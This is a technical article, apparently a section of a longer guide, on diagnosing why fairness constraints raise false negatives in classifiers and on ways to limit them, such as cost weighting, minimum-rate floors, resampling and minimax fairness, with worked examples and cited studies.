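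But if a constraint is acceptable only with some protection against unnecessary harm, as this reply implies, then the gap alone is an inadequate measure of fairness. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue this and propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group. The Meta settlement illustrates the problem, because a company can comply fully even if fewer people in every group see the ads.

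Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds because of the incentives it creates. If a lender's predictions for every group can be only as accurate as those for the group it predicts worst, poor predictions cost it money, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group. The temporary loss to the other group might then be worth accepting. This argument depends on the losses falling on whoever can improve the predictions. Meta's system passed much of the loss on to advertisers, who have no control over the delivery algorithm. In Ontario, advisors and students would bear the consequences, while the vendor controls the model.

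Both sides also face the difficulty that a lower rate of positive predictions isn't always a loss. When a programme has limited places, rejecting someone from the advantaged group makes room for someone else, who may come from another group. In Ontario, a successful student whom the system wrongly flags has an unnecessary meeting with an advisor, whereas a struggling student whom it misses gets no help. A method that lowered every group's true positive rate there would look like levelling down, but it could leave students better off if the college had enough advisors.

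## How to find the cause of extra false negatives

When false negatives rise after a developer adds a fairness constraint, the classifier may be selecting fewer people, different people, or both. The rise may also come from the training objective, wrong labels or chance. The checks below start with those that take the least work. Most need only a set of labeled people and the scores and predictions for them from two models, one with the constraint and one without. Later checks require another training run and some new labels.

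### Fix the coding, then tabulate the counts

The developer should first write down which outcome counts as positive. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, can expose a coding mistake. A useful model's AUC drops below 0.5 if someone reverses only the labels or only the scores, but it doesn't change if they reverse both.

In *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024), one fairness method reduced the AUC from 0.882 to 0.122 and accuracy from 90% to 22% on law school data, where "positive" means passing the bar exam. Together with the selection rates, these figures imply that the FNR rose from about 2% to 78%. This looks more like a sign error than an effect of enforcing fairness, because reversing the method's scores would give an AUC of 0.878, almost the original value. Goethals and colleagues instead treat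 the result as evidence of how random such methods can be.

Developers should also record which rate the method equalizes, how strictly, and for which groups. The software's documentation may omit these details. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, searched the online documentation of 20 implementations of fairness methods. They found no definition of the fairness criterion for three of them, and for five they found nothing on whether the method guarantees it.

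The next step is to count true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives for each group, before and after the constraint. A ratio between groups can't replace these counts. In one test in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the ratio between income groups' rates of predicted default went from 2.778 to 0.973 because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. Predicting default for 4% or 90% of borrowers in every quartile would have given the same ratio, but very different numbers of missed defaulters and borrowers wrongly predicted to default.

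### Count the changed predictions in each direction

Totals hide changes that cancel out. In the earlier two-group example, demographic parity changed about 1,125 of 12,000 predictions:

| Change | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative (group A) | 348 | 277 |
| Negative to positive (group B) | 218 | 283 |

False negatives rise by 348 − 218, or 130, but the decision changes for 566 truly positive people.

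Sometimes a fairness method changes predictions almost entirely in one direction. When McConvey and colleagues applied group-balanced conformal prediction to gender in the Ontario college data, it changed 14,329 of 42,138 predictions, almost all from positive to negative. Two of their other methods changed no predictions for gender. If false negatives rise after a method that changes no predictions, the cause must be something else.

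Methods that retrain the model also change predictions for reasons unrelated to fairness. Krco and colleagues found that more than a third of the changes one such method made on the Adult income data did nothing to narrow the gap. A developer can see how many changes retraining alone causes by retraining the unconstrained model with a new random seed and comparing its predictions with the original model's.

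### Separate fewer selections from different selections

A classifier that selects fewer people will usually miss more positives, even if it chooses well. To isolate this effect, the developer restores the original number of selections while keeping the constraint. For the two-group example, this gives:

| | Selected | False negatives | FNR | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1,875 | 1,975 | 61.7% | 650 |
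| Parity, original number selected | 1,875 | 2,044 | 63.9% | 719 |
| Parity, most accurate thresholds | 1,751 | 2,105 | 65.8% | 656 |

Lowering the parity thresholds from 0.618 and 0.382 to 0.605 and 0.371 brings the total number of people selected back to 1,875. The FNR falls from 65.8% to 63.9%, so selecting fewer people accounts for 1.9 of the 4.1 added percentage points (61 of the 130 extra false negatives), and selecting different people accounts for the other 2.2 points (69 false negatives). Restoring the selections also adds 63 false positives, so total errors hardly change.

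The split depends on the order of the steps. If the developer first cut selections to 1,751 with a common threshold and then imposed parity, selecting fewer people would account for 63 of the extra false negatives and selecting different people for 67.

The two orders nearly agree here, but they can differ widely. In the earlier example with strong, middle and weak applicants, a group-blind parity constraint cut selections from 900 to 400 and added 275 false negatives. Restoring the 900 selections under parity means accepting all the strong applicants and a random 31% of the others, which removes 120 of the 275. The other order compares the parity classifier with the most accurate unconstrained classifier that selects 400 people. Both accept only the strong applicants, so selecting fewer people accounts for all 275. A developer should report both figures, or at least state which order they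 used.

A developer without access to the scores can still roughly split the extra false negatives into two parts. By the accounting identity, these equal half the drop in selections plus half the rise in total errors. In the two-group example, the parts are 62 and 68.

Other constraints need a different adjustment. Under equal opportunity, the developer lowers both thresholds while keeping the true positive rates equal. Under equalized odds, the developer moves both groups to a point further right on the lower ROC curve. If the developer applied the fairness method during training, changing the threshold can reopen the gap between groups, so the developer has to measure it again.

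### Check whether rankings within groups changed

A classifier can select different people by taking more from one group and fewer from another, while still choosing the highest-scoring people in each. It can also change the order within a group. Goethals and colleagues measure changes in order with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people in two rankings. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

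Researchers trained a neural network on five datasets and applied seven fairness methods with default settings. Three of the methods adjust only the finished predictions, so the scores keep their order and tau is 1. The other four changed the order on every dataset. On Adult, tau within groups was about 0.8 for adversarial debiasing, which means that roughly one pair in ten switched places. Tau was close to zero for the method called "learning fair representations".

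Tau doesn't show whether the new order is better or worse, but the AUC within each group does. The table gives results for Adult, with error rates calculated from the accuracy, selection rate and base rate that Goethals and colleagues report.

| | Selected | AUC, women | AUC, men | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 39% | 13% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 54% | 7% |
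| Threshold optimizer | 16.7% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 58% | 9% |
| Reject option classification | 39.3% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 25% | 28% |
| Learning fair representations | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 98% | 0% |

Adversarial debiasing ranked people slightly better within both groups, and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.0%. But the FNR still rose by 15 points, because the model selected about a third fewer people. With learning fair representations, restoring the selection rate would not help much, because the model ranks people within each group no better than chance.

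Knowing which method was used isn't enough to diagnose extra false negatives, because the same method can raise or lower the acceptance rate. Reject option classification, used for demographic parity on Adult, raised the rate to 39% here but cut it to about 9% when Krco and colleagues used it.

Goethals and colleagues also prove when reranking can be justified. Suppose a biased model scores women 10% lower than men with the same education. This distorts comparisons between women and men but not the order among women, so a lower threshold for women corrects it completely. If bias never changes the order within a group, separate thresholds are enough, and reranking has no accuracy benefit. If bias changes that order, reranking may correct it, but the correction can look like a loss when the developer measures accuracy against biased labels. A group-blind classifier may have to rerank in either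 case.

Equalized-odds post-processing can also add false negatives by making some decisions at random. Even if the scores keep their order, it can reject a person and select someone in the same group with a lower score. To measure how many false negatives this adds, the developer keeps the number selected in each group but takes the highest-scoring people. In the two-group example, the equalized-odds classifier selects 941 people from group A, and taking the top 941 would find 44 more positives. Randomization therefore accounts for 44 of the 187 false negatives that equalized odds adds.

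### Compare with an unconstrained model trained on the same data

A model may miss most positives simply because they are rare. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, trained several types of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset, with no fairness constraint. When 1% of the sample was positive, a random forest missed 97% of the positives on average and logistic regression missed 96%, but naive Bayes, a probabilistic classifier, missed only 14%. Each of these samples had 11 positives, so the averages over 50 repetitions are rough, but the gap between naive Bayes and the other two is very large. Comparing a constrained random forest with an unconstrained naive Bayes model would therefore make almost any constraint appear to cause a large rise in false negatives.

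The comparison model should have the same algorithm, training data, class weights, resampling and calibration as the constrained one. In Ontario, calibration alone cut women's FNR from 6.9% to 3.4%, and the reject option method then raised it to 5.9%. Someone who compared that 5.9% with the uncalibrated model's 6.9% would wrongly conclude that the fairness method had reduced women's false negatives.

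To separate the constraint from the training objective, a developer can train four models: with and without the constraint, and with and without extra weight on false negatives. In the two-group example, the overall FNR would be:

| | No constraint | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors count equally | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| False negatives count four times as much | 16.4% | 16.0% |

The weights change the FNR by 45 to 50 points, whereas parity raises it by about four points or lowers it slightly. A developer who saw only the top-right model could easily blame parity for most of its false negatives.

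### Check the labels and the base rate

The previous checks assume that the recorded labels are correct, which more analysis of the same records can't confirm. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), biased measurement and real historical disadvantage leave very similar patterns in observed data but call for different remedies. It finds that adjusting scores after training works as long as the labels have no measurement bias. To check for this bias, the developer needs better labels for at least a sample of people.

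For example, suppose a hospital's records list 50 of 1,000 patients as having a disease, and the classifier missed 15 of them, for an FNR of 30%. The classifier also flagged 95 of the 950 recorded negatives. Doctors re-examine 50 of those 95 and find the disease in 10, which suggests 19 unrecorded true positives. They also re-examine 100 of the 855 recorded negatives the classifier didn't flag and find two with the disease, which suggests 17 unrecorded false negatives. The corrected FNR is (15 + 17)/(50 + 19 + 17), or 37%.

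Much of that estimate depends on two patients. Two cases in 100 are consistent with a true share from about 0.2% to 7%, which would put the FNR between 24% and 58%.

A developer who only wants to know whether the constraint added false negatives can review just the people whose predictions differ between the two models. Everyone else contributes equally to both models' false negative counts, whatever their true labels. In the two-group example, this means reviewing at most 1,125 people instead of 12,000.

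Both models should also make predictions for the same recent group of people. If the "before" figures come from last year's test data and the "after" figures from this year's live system, the comparison mixes the effect of the constraint with any change in the population. If the unconstrained model's FNR also rises on recent data, the features or the record-keeping have probably changed, because a new base rate alone would not change the FNR.

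The base rate can still make the thresholds wrong. To check this, the developer sorts each group's members into bands by score and compares the scores in each band with the actual outcomes. If positives are much more common than the scores imply, the thresholds are too strict, with or without a fairness constraint.

### How much of the change could be chance

The FNR is calculated only from people whose true label is positive, so even a large test set can give an imprecise estimate. If 5% of 1,000 people are positive, an FNR of 30% is based on 50 people. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 43%. An FPR of 10% in the same data is based on 950 people and has a standard error of about one point. Reducing the FNR's standard error to two points would take 525 positives, or 10,500 people at the same 5% rate.

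The estimated difference in FNR between two models is less uncertain if both make predictions for the same people. Suppose the constraint raises the FNR from 30% to 40% among 50 positives, because the classifier misses six that it had found before and finds one that it had missed. The standard error of the difference would be 9.5 points with two separate samples, but it is about five points here. The evidence is still weak, because if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time.

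Estimates for small groups are less precise. If 10 of the 50 positives belong to one group, the standard error of that group's FNR is 14.5 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, are unreliable for extremely small samples, and develops a method based on Bayesian estimates. For example, if a group has five positives and the classifier finds them all, every resample gives an FNR of 0%. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 39%.

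Picking out the largest gap among many groups exaggerates its size. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), the source of the census audit described earlier, notes this bias in its own comparison of about a dozen subgroups. If 12 groups have 50 positives each and the same true FNR of 30%, their highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by about 21 percentage points on average.

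Tiny groups can reverse a conclusion. In the COMPAS test in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, parity seemed to widen the gap for two of the three models with all groups included. Among groups with at least 30 test records, which cover 1,227 of the 1,235 people, parity narrowed the gap for all three. But leaving out small groups means learning nothing about them.

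### Fairness measures when positives are rare

Brzezinski and colleagues studied how six fairness measures behave as the proportions of classes and groups change. They calculated each measure for all 553 million possible combinations of classifier results for 56 people in two groups.

Equal opportunity requires the gap in true positive rates between groups to be zero, but this gap is unstable when positives are rare. For example, if each group has one positive, the gap can only be −100, 0 or 100 percentage points, and two of the four possible outcomes count as perfectly fair. If a group has no positives, the gap is undefined. The gap in false positive rates has the same problem when negatives are rare.

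Gaps in selection rates and accuracy were more stable because they are calculated from everyone in each group, while gaps in precision were among the least stable. The relative size of the groups had little effect on the chance of perfect fairness, though very small groups often made a measure undefined.

The calculation treats every possible result as equally likely, including those of very bad classifiers. Brzezinski and colleagues also acknowledge that such a small population may exaggerate how often perfect fairness and undefined values occur. But in their experiment with real classifiers on the Adult dataset, the equal-opportunity gap was also unstable when positives were rare.

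It is better to report the gap in true positive rates with its confidence interval, and to collect more positives if the interval is too wide. Some researchers conclude that gaps in selection rates and accuracy are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data, but neither shows how many positives the classifier missed.

### Repeat the runs with other random seeds

Training the same model again can also change its errors. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports results from a small neural network trained on census income data, with 50 runs for each setup. The gap in error rates between women and men varied far more from run to run than overall performance did. Most of this variation came from the order of the training data, and very little from the network's starting weights. Predictions for underrepresented groups were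 the least stable. The variation in the gap persisted under three fairness methods.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, treats a difference between two single runs as larger than the variation between seeds only if it exceeds 2.77 standard deviations. If the FNR has a standard deviation of two points across seeds, the threshold is 5.5 points.

More runs can detect smaller differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, the standard formula, which reproduces the study's figures, is

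runs per model ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation/d)²

Detecting a two-point rise in that FNR would therefore take 16 runs of each model. For one of the study's own measures, the required number was 94, which the study calls "more than anyone will train". The study estimated the standard deviations from only six runs, so these run counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Running more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set, because every run uses the same few positives. It also can't reveal a systematic mistake. McConvey and colleagues ran one method with 20 seeds, and in every run all 706 changed predictions were for international students, who already had the higher rate of positive predictions.

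### From pattern to cause

More than one of these patterns can appear at once.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| AUC far below 0.5 | Someone reversed the labels or the scores | Correct the coding and recalculate both error rates |
| Selections fall, errors barely rise and rankings stay the same | Stricter thresholds overall | Restore the original number selected while keeping the constraint |
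| Selections stay the same, errors rise and rankings stay the same | Places moved to people less likely to be positive | Compare the share of positives among people dropped and people added |
| AUC falls within a group | The new model ranks people worse | Apply separate thresholds to the original scores, at least as a test |
| Scores keep their order, but decisions don't follow it | Random decisions | Take the same number from each group, highest scores first |
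| The classifier rejects nearly everyone, and the gap is close to zero | A training objective that rewards rejecting everyone | Retrain with balanced error |
| A matching unconstrained model misses almost as many positives | Class imbalance or the training objective | Retrain both models with more weight on false negatives |
| False negatives rise on recorded labels but not on reviewed ones | Wrong labels | Review more of the people whose predictions changed |
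| Both models miss a larger share of positives on recent data | Changed features or record-keeping | Compare scores with outcomes in each group |
| The rise varies between seeds or rests on few positives | Chance | Run more seeds, or collect more positives |

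## Ways to limit false negatives under a fairness constraint

The best correction depends on why false negatives rose. If the constraint made the classifier select fewer people, a developer can penalize false negatives more heavily or set a minimum true positive rate. If training pushed the classifier towards rejecting everyone, rebalancing the data may help. If equalized odds is making predictions worse for the group that is easier to classify, the developer can instead limit errors in the group with the highest error rate. Most of these corrections add false positives, and some require the classifier to use group membership.

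### Charge more for a false negative

Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Rejecting a person with score s costs s × C_FN on average, and accepting that person costs (1 − s) × C_FP. Accepting is cheaper when

s > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 1/2 if the two errors cost the same, and 0.2 if a false negative costs four times as much. In the example with 12,000 people, the results with and without a demographic parity constraint are:

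| Cost of a false negative, relative to a false positive | Threshold, no constraint | Parity thresholds, A and B | FNR, no constraint | FNR, parity | False negatives, parity | False positives, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62, 0.38 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 2,105 | 656 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42, 0.24 | 36.4% | 37.4% | 1,196 | 1,964 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.26, 0.14 | 16.4% | 16.0% | 511 | 3,880 |

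Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 2 adds about 1.4 false positives for each false negative it removes, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds 2.8. This number keeps rising because people with lower scores are less likely to be positive. At a threshold of s, avoiding one more false negative adds (1 − s)/s false positives, which is 9 at a threshold of 0.1.

Choosing the costs is the hard part. Chouldechova cites estimates of the cost of missing a reoffender that imply thresholds from 0.28 down to 0.06 or less.

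A developer can also make false negatives count more in training by giving positives more weight. A weight of four multiplies the odds in every score by four, so a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores is equivalent to a threshold of 0.2 on correct scores. Using both the weight and the lower threshold would make the same adjustment twice, and the classifier would accept anyone with a correct score above about 0.06.

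### Set a minimum rate for every group

A higher penalty for false negatives discourages rejections, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that rejects nearly everyone in a group. A minimum rate constraint does, by requiring every group's true positive rate, selection rate or precision to reach a chosen floor. The term comes from *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell. Making one group worse off helps meet the floor only if another group needs what it gives up.

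Here is how two floors on the true positive rate compare with equal opportunity in the same example, when both errors cost the same:

| | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Floor of 35% | Floor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, group A | 50.0% | 64.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FNR, group B | 81.3% | 64.8% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| FNR, overall | 61.7% | 64.8% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Selected | 1,875 | 1,784 | 2,317 | 2,830 |
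| False positives | 650 | 657 | 897 | 1,230 |
| Total errors | 2,625 | 2,730 | 2,677 | 2,830 |

(In the last column, selections equal errors because the classifier finds exactly half of the positives.)

The 35% floor helps group B about as much as equal opportunity does, without changing the results for group A. It also produces fewer errors, because it doesn't require the groups to have equal true positive rates. The 50% floor satisfies equal opportunity exactly, by raising group B's rate to group A's original rate. Compared with no constraint, it removes 375 false negatives and adds 580 false positives.

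Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern for selection rates on the Adult income data. As they raised the minimum rate, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. Reaching a given level of equality this way usually reduced accuracy more than an ordinary parity constraint did. They plotted results only for the training data, so the curves don't show how well the minimum rates would hold for new people.

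A minimum selection rate needs no labels, which helps when the records are unreliable, but a classifier can meet it by selecting the wrong people. In the Ontario college study, McConvey and colleagues used one method to limit the gap between domestic and international students. With a limit of ten percentage points, the method changed few predictions, but with a limit of five, it predicted success for nobody. A minimum selection rate would have prevented the second result.

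*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source toolkit that can enforce such floors. It tries many combinations of group thresholds and keeps the one that does best on a chosen measure, such as accuracy, while meeting the constraint. Search time grows exponentially with the number of groups. On the Adult dataset, the search took under a second for four groups and 43 seconds for five.

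The OxonFair toolkit sets thresholds on data that the model didn't see in training, which matters for models that memorize their training data. In one test, a decision tree made no errors on its training data, so a Fairlearn method found no gap in true positive rates between groups to correct. On new data the gap was 8.8 points, and OxonFair reduced it to 1.1 points at the same accuracy.

With few positives, the developer has to aim above the floor. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, derive how far. If the smallest group has m positives in the validation data and n in the test data, the target for a floor of k is

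k + z × √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a floor of 70% and 60 positives in each set, the developer should aim for about 84% on the validation data. With 600 positives in each, 74% is enough.

To use scarce data more efficiently, Rystrøm and colleagues also trained 21 image classifiers on different parts of the data, enforced the constraint for each on data it wasn't trained on, and combined their predictions by majority vote. They averaged the best accuracy at each floor from 50% to 100%. On a dermatology dataset whose smallest group had 60 positives, the ensemble averaged 67.7%, against 51.3% for an ordinary model with one shared threshold.

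If each classifier finds more than half of every group's positives and their errors are independent, the vote finds at least as many positives as the average classifier. The errors are probably not fully independent, since all 21 classifiers share the same underlying network.

### Rebalance the data by class and group

Adjusting thresholds can't help much when a model has learned almost nothing about the positives in a small group. One remedy is to add more of those positives to the training data. Ordinary oversampling balances the two classes but ignores groups. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, proposed Fair Oversampling, which adds artificial examples of the rarer class until the two classes are the same size within each group. Each artificial example blends a real example with one of its nearest neighbours.

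On Adult, Dablain and colleagues first tried this with a support vector machine:

| | Balanced accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70.5% | 31 points |
| Ordinary oversampling (SMOTE) | 80.4% | 33 points |
| Fair Oversampling | 79.4% | 6 points |

They also combined Fair Oversampling with a learner that already had a fairness constraint. Balanced accuracy rose from 66.8% to 73.9%, and the gap stayed near one point. They don't report false negative rates, but the increase in balanced accuracy means that the sum of the false positive and false negative rates fell by about 14 points. Unless the false positive rate also fell, the false negative rate fell by at least that much. On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly balanced, the gain was less than one point. On a small German credit dataset, adding the method to another fairness-aware learner widened the gap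 from 5 to 10 points.

Roy, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Multi-fairness under class-imbalance*, reweight the data during training instead. They define Multi-Max Mistreatment as the largest gap between groups in false negative or false positive rate, across all protected attributes, such as age and marital status. Their boosting method gives extra weight to misclassified people in the group with the higher error rate. It then picks a stopping point that balances this measure against total error and the difference between the overall false negative and false positive rates. The last term is essential because a classifier that rejects everyone has zero Multi-Max Mistreatment.

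On the Bank data, where about 10% of customers are positive, Roy and colleagues' method found 72% of the positives in the worst-served protected group. A Fairlearn method had a lower mistreatment score but found only 21%. Roy and colleagues' method had an overall accuracy of 81% instead of 88%, but much of that loss may be avoidable, since another method that makes errors less dependent on group membership found 69% with an accuracy of 89%.

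More recent results for resampling are positive but mixed. In 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, Fair-SMOTE raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by more than it lowered the advantaged group's.

Resampling also distorts the scores. If a developer copies a group's positives until they match its negatives, the odds in each score rise by a factor of (1 − p)/p, where p is the group's base rate. In the 12,000-person example, the odds double in group A and quadruple in group B. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of 1/3 in group A and 1/5 in group B. (With artificial examples instead of copies, this is only approximate.)

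For a model that can use group membership, resampling therefore works like lowering each group's threshold. In the example, it brings the groups' false negative rates to 25.9% and 26.3%, and their false positive rates to 29.6% and 32.8%. These rates are close to equalized odds without an explicit constraint, but total errors rise from 2,625 to 3,592.

The new scores are too high to read as probabilities, so the developer should recalibrate them on data that hasn't been resampled. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) note in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* that standard methods work if the developer fits them to each group separately. One of these is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes. After recalibration, a threshold of 0.5 would bring back most of the original false negatives, so the developer also has to lower the thresholds,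 to 1/3 and 1/5 in this example.

### Limit the worst group's error instead of the gap

Minimax fairness minimizes the highest group error rate instead of requiring all groups to have equal error rates. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that no group can do worse under it than under equal error rates. If some solution gives every group the same error rate, the highest group error rate in the minimax solution is no greater than that shared rate.

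The algorithm alternates between training a model on weighted data and increasing each group's weight according to its error, then averages all the models it has trained. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, the highest group error was about 32.5%, while equalizing the errors raised every group's error to between 38% and 39%. These results are on the training data, and the models could use group membership.

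A low error rate doesn't guarantee few false negatives, though. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard group with a 10% base rate, the most accurate classifier that satisfied equalized odds rejected everyone. Minimax fairness lets the easy group keep its better classifier, so total false negatives fall from 200 to 120. But the hard group still has an FNR of 100%, because rejecting all its members gives an error rate of only 10%.

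Diana and colleagues cap the false negative rate in each group and minimize total error subject to that cap. Minimizing the worst group's false negative rate alone doesn't work because, as they note, a classifier can bring it to zero by accepting everyone. A 30% cap on the false negative rate is equivalent to a 70% floor on the true positive rate.

### Choose the error rates directly

A developer who knows which error rates are acceptable can use them to set targets for the classifier. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* describes a method that first finds the best combination of true and false positive rates that each group's ROC curve allows under the constraints. It then randomly changes as few of the classifier's decisions as possible to reach those rates. The developer can give false negatives more weight when choosing the targets.

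One version keeps the classifier's decision most of the time and otherwise accepts at random with a fixed probability. Suppose a group's classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and the target is 60% and 10%. Keeping a random two thirds of the decisions and replacing the rest with a 20% chance of acceptance gives exactly the target rates. This target is worse than the original classifier on both rates, and the method still reaches it, so the targets themselves need minimum standards.

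In tests with four constraints applied at once, accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on census income data. The reported share of changed decisions was only about 6% on COMPAS and 3% on the census data. Those figures can't include every change from the original classifier, because a ten-point fall in accuracy requires at least 10% of predictions to change. They probably count only the random changes made after the thresholds had moved. The main results include gaps between groups but not false negative rates, so they don't show who was affected by the added errors.

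### When fewer false negatives cost too much

If a classifier already makes as few errors as its data and features allow, removing 100 false negatives must add at least 100 false positives. Both can fall only if the classifier was making avoidable errors, for example through random decisions or poor training, or if the developer obtains better data or features. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, and describe levelling up as deliberately producing more false positives for disadvantaged groups and paying for the follow-up, such as more frequent cancer screening.

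Accepting more false positives to reduce false negatives is reasonable when a second check is cheap and safe, but much harder to defend when a false positive does serious damage. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention wrongful arrests after facial recognition and unnecessary surgery after mammograms. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, add that a loan a borrower can't repay may end in bankruptcy, and that intrusive follow-up tests are occasionally fatal.

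Limited capacity can also prevent the exchange. Goethals and colleagues prove that when the number of selections is fixed, helping the worst-off group as much as possible results in equal harm across groups. If the 12,000-person example allows only 1,875 selections, the lowest achievable FNR for the worse-off group is about 63.4%, and group A's FNR rises from 50% to the same level. The 50% floor can't be met because it requires 2,830 selections. With capacity fixed, levelling down would mean leaving places empty rather than taking them from the advantaged group for the worse-off group.

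*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves a similar result for the share of each group's members who are true positives. Equalizing that share does not satisfy equal opportunity when base rates differ. If the classifier correctly selects 6% of each group, it finds 60% of the positives in a group with a 10% base rate but only 20% in a group with a 30% base rate.

When capacity is fixed, enforcing fairness often reduces precision only slightly. Across six datasets, Goethals and colleagues found that equal opportunity reduced precision, averaged over all selection rates, by at most 1.4 points, and demographic parity by up to 6.9 points. The loss at a particular selection rate could be much larger than the average.

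The law can rule out the simplest corrections, such as separate thresholds by race or sex in US lending and employment tests. OxonFair can estimate group membership and use the estimate to set thresholds, but this may not solve the legal problem, since the lender would still treat applicants differently according to their probable race or sex.

A developer in this position can still lower a single threshold for everyone. Assuming the scores in the example don't use group membership, a shared threshold of 0.31 gives both groups a true positive rate of at least 50%. It produces 2,023 false positives, compared with 1,230 under separate thresholds. Group A's true positive rate rises to 77%, so a gap between the groups remains. Minimax training is another option because the finished model doesn't need group membership as an input, although Diana and colleagues included it in their experiments.
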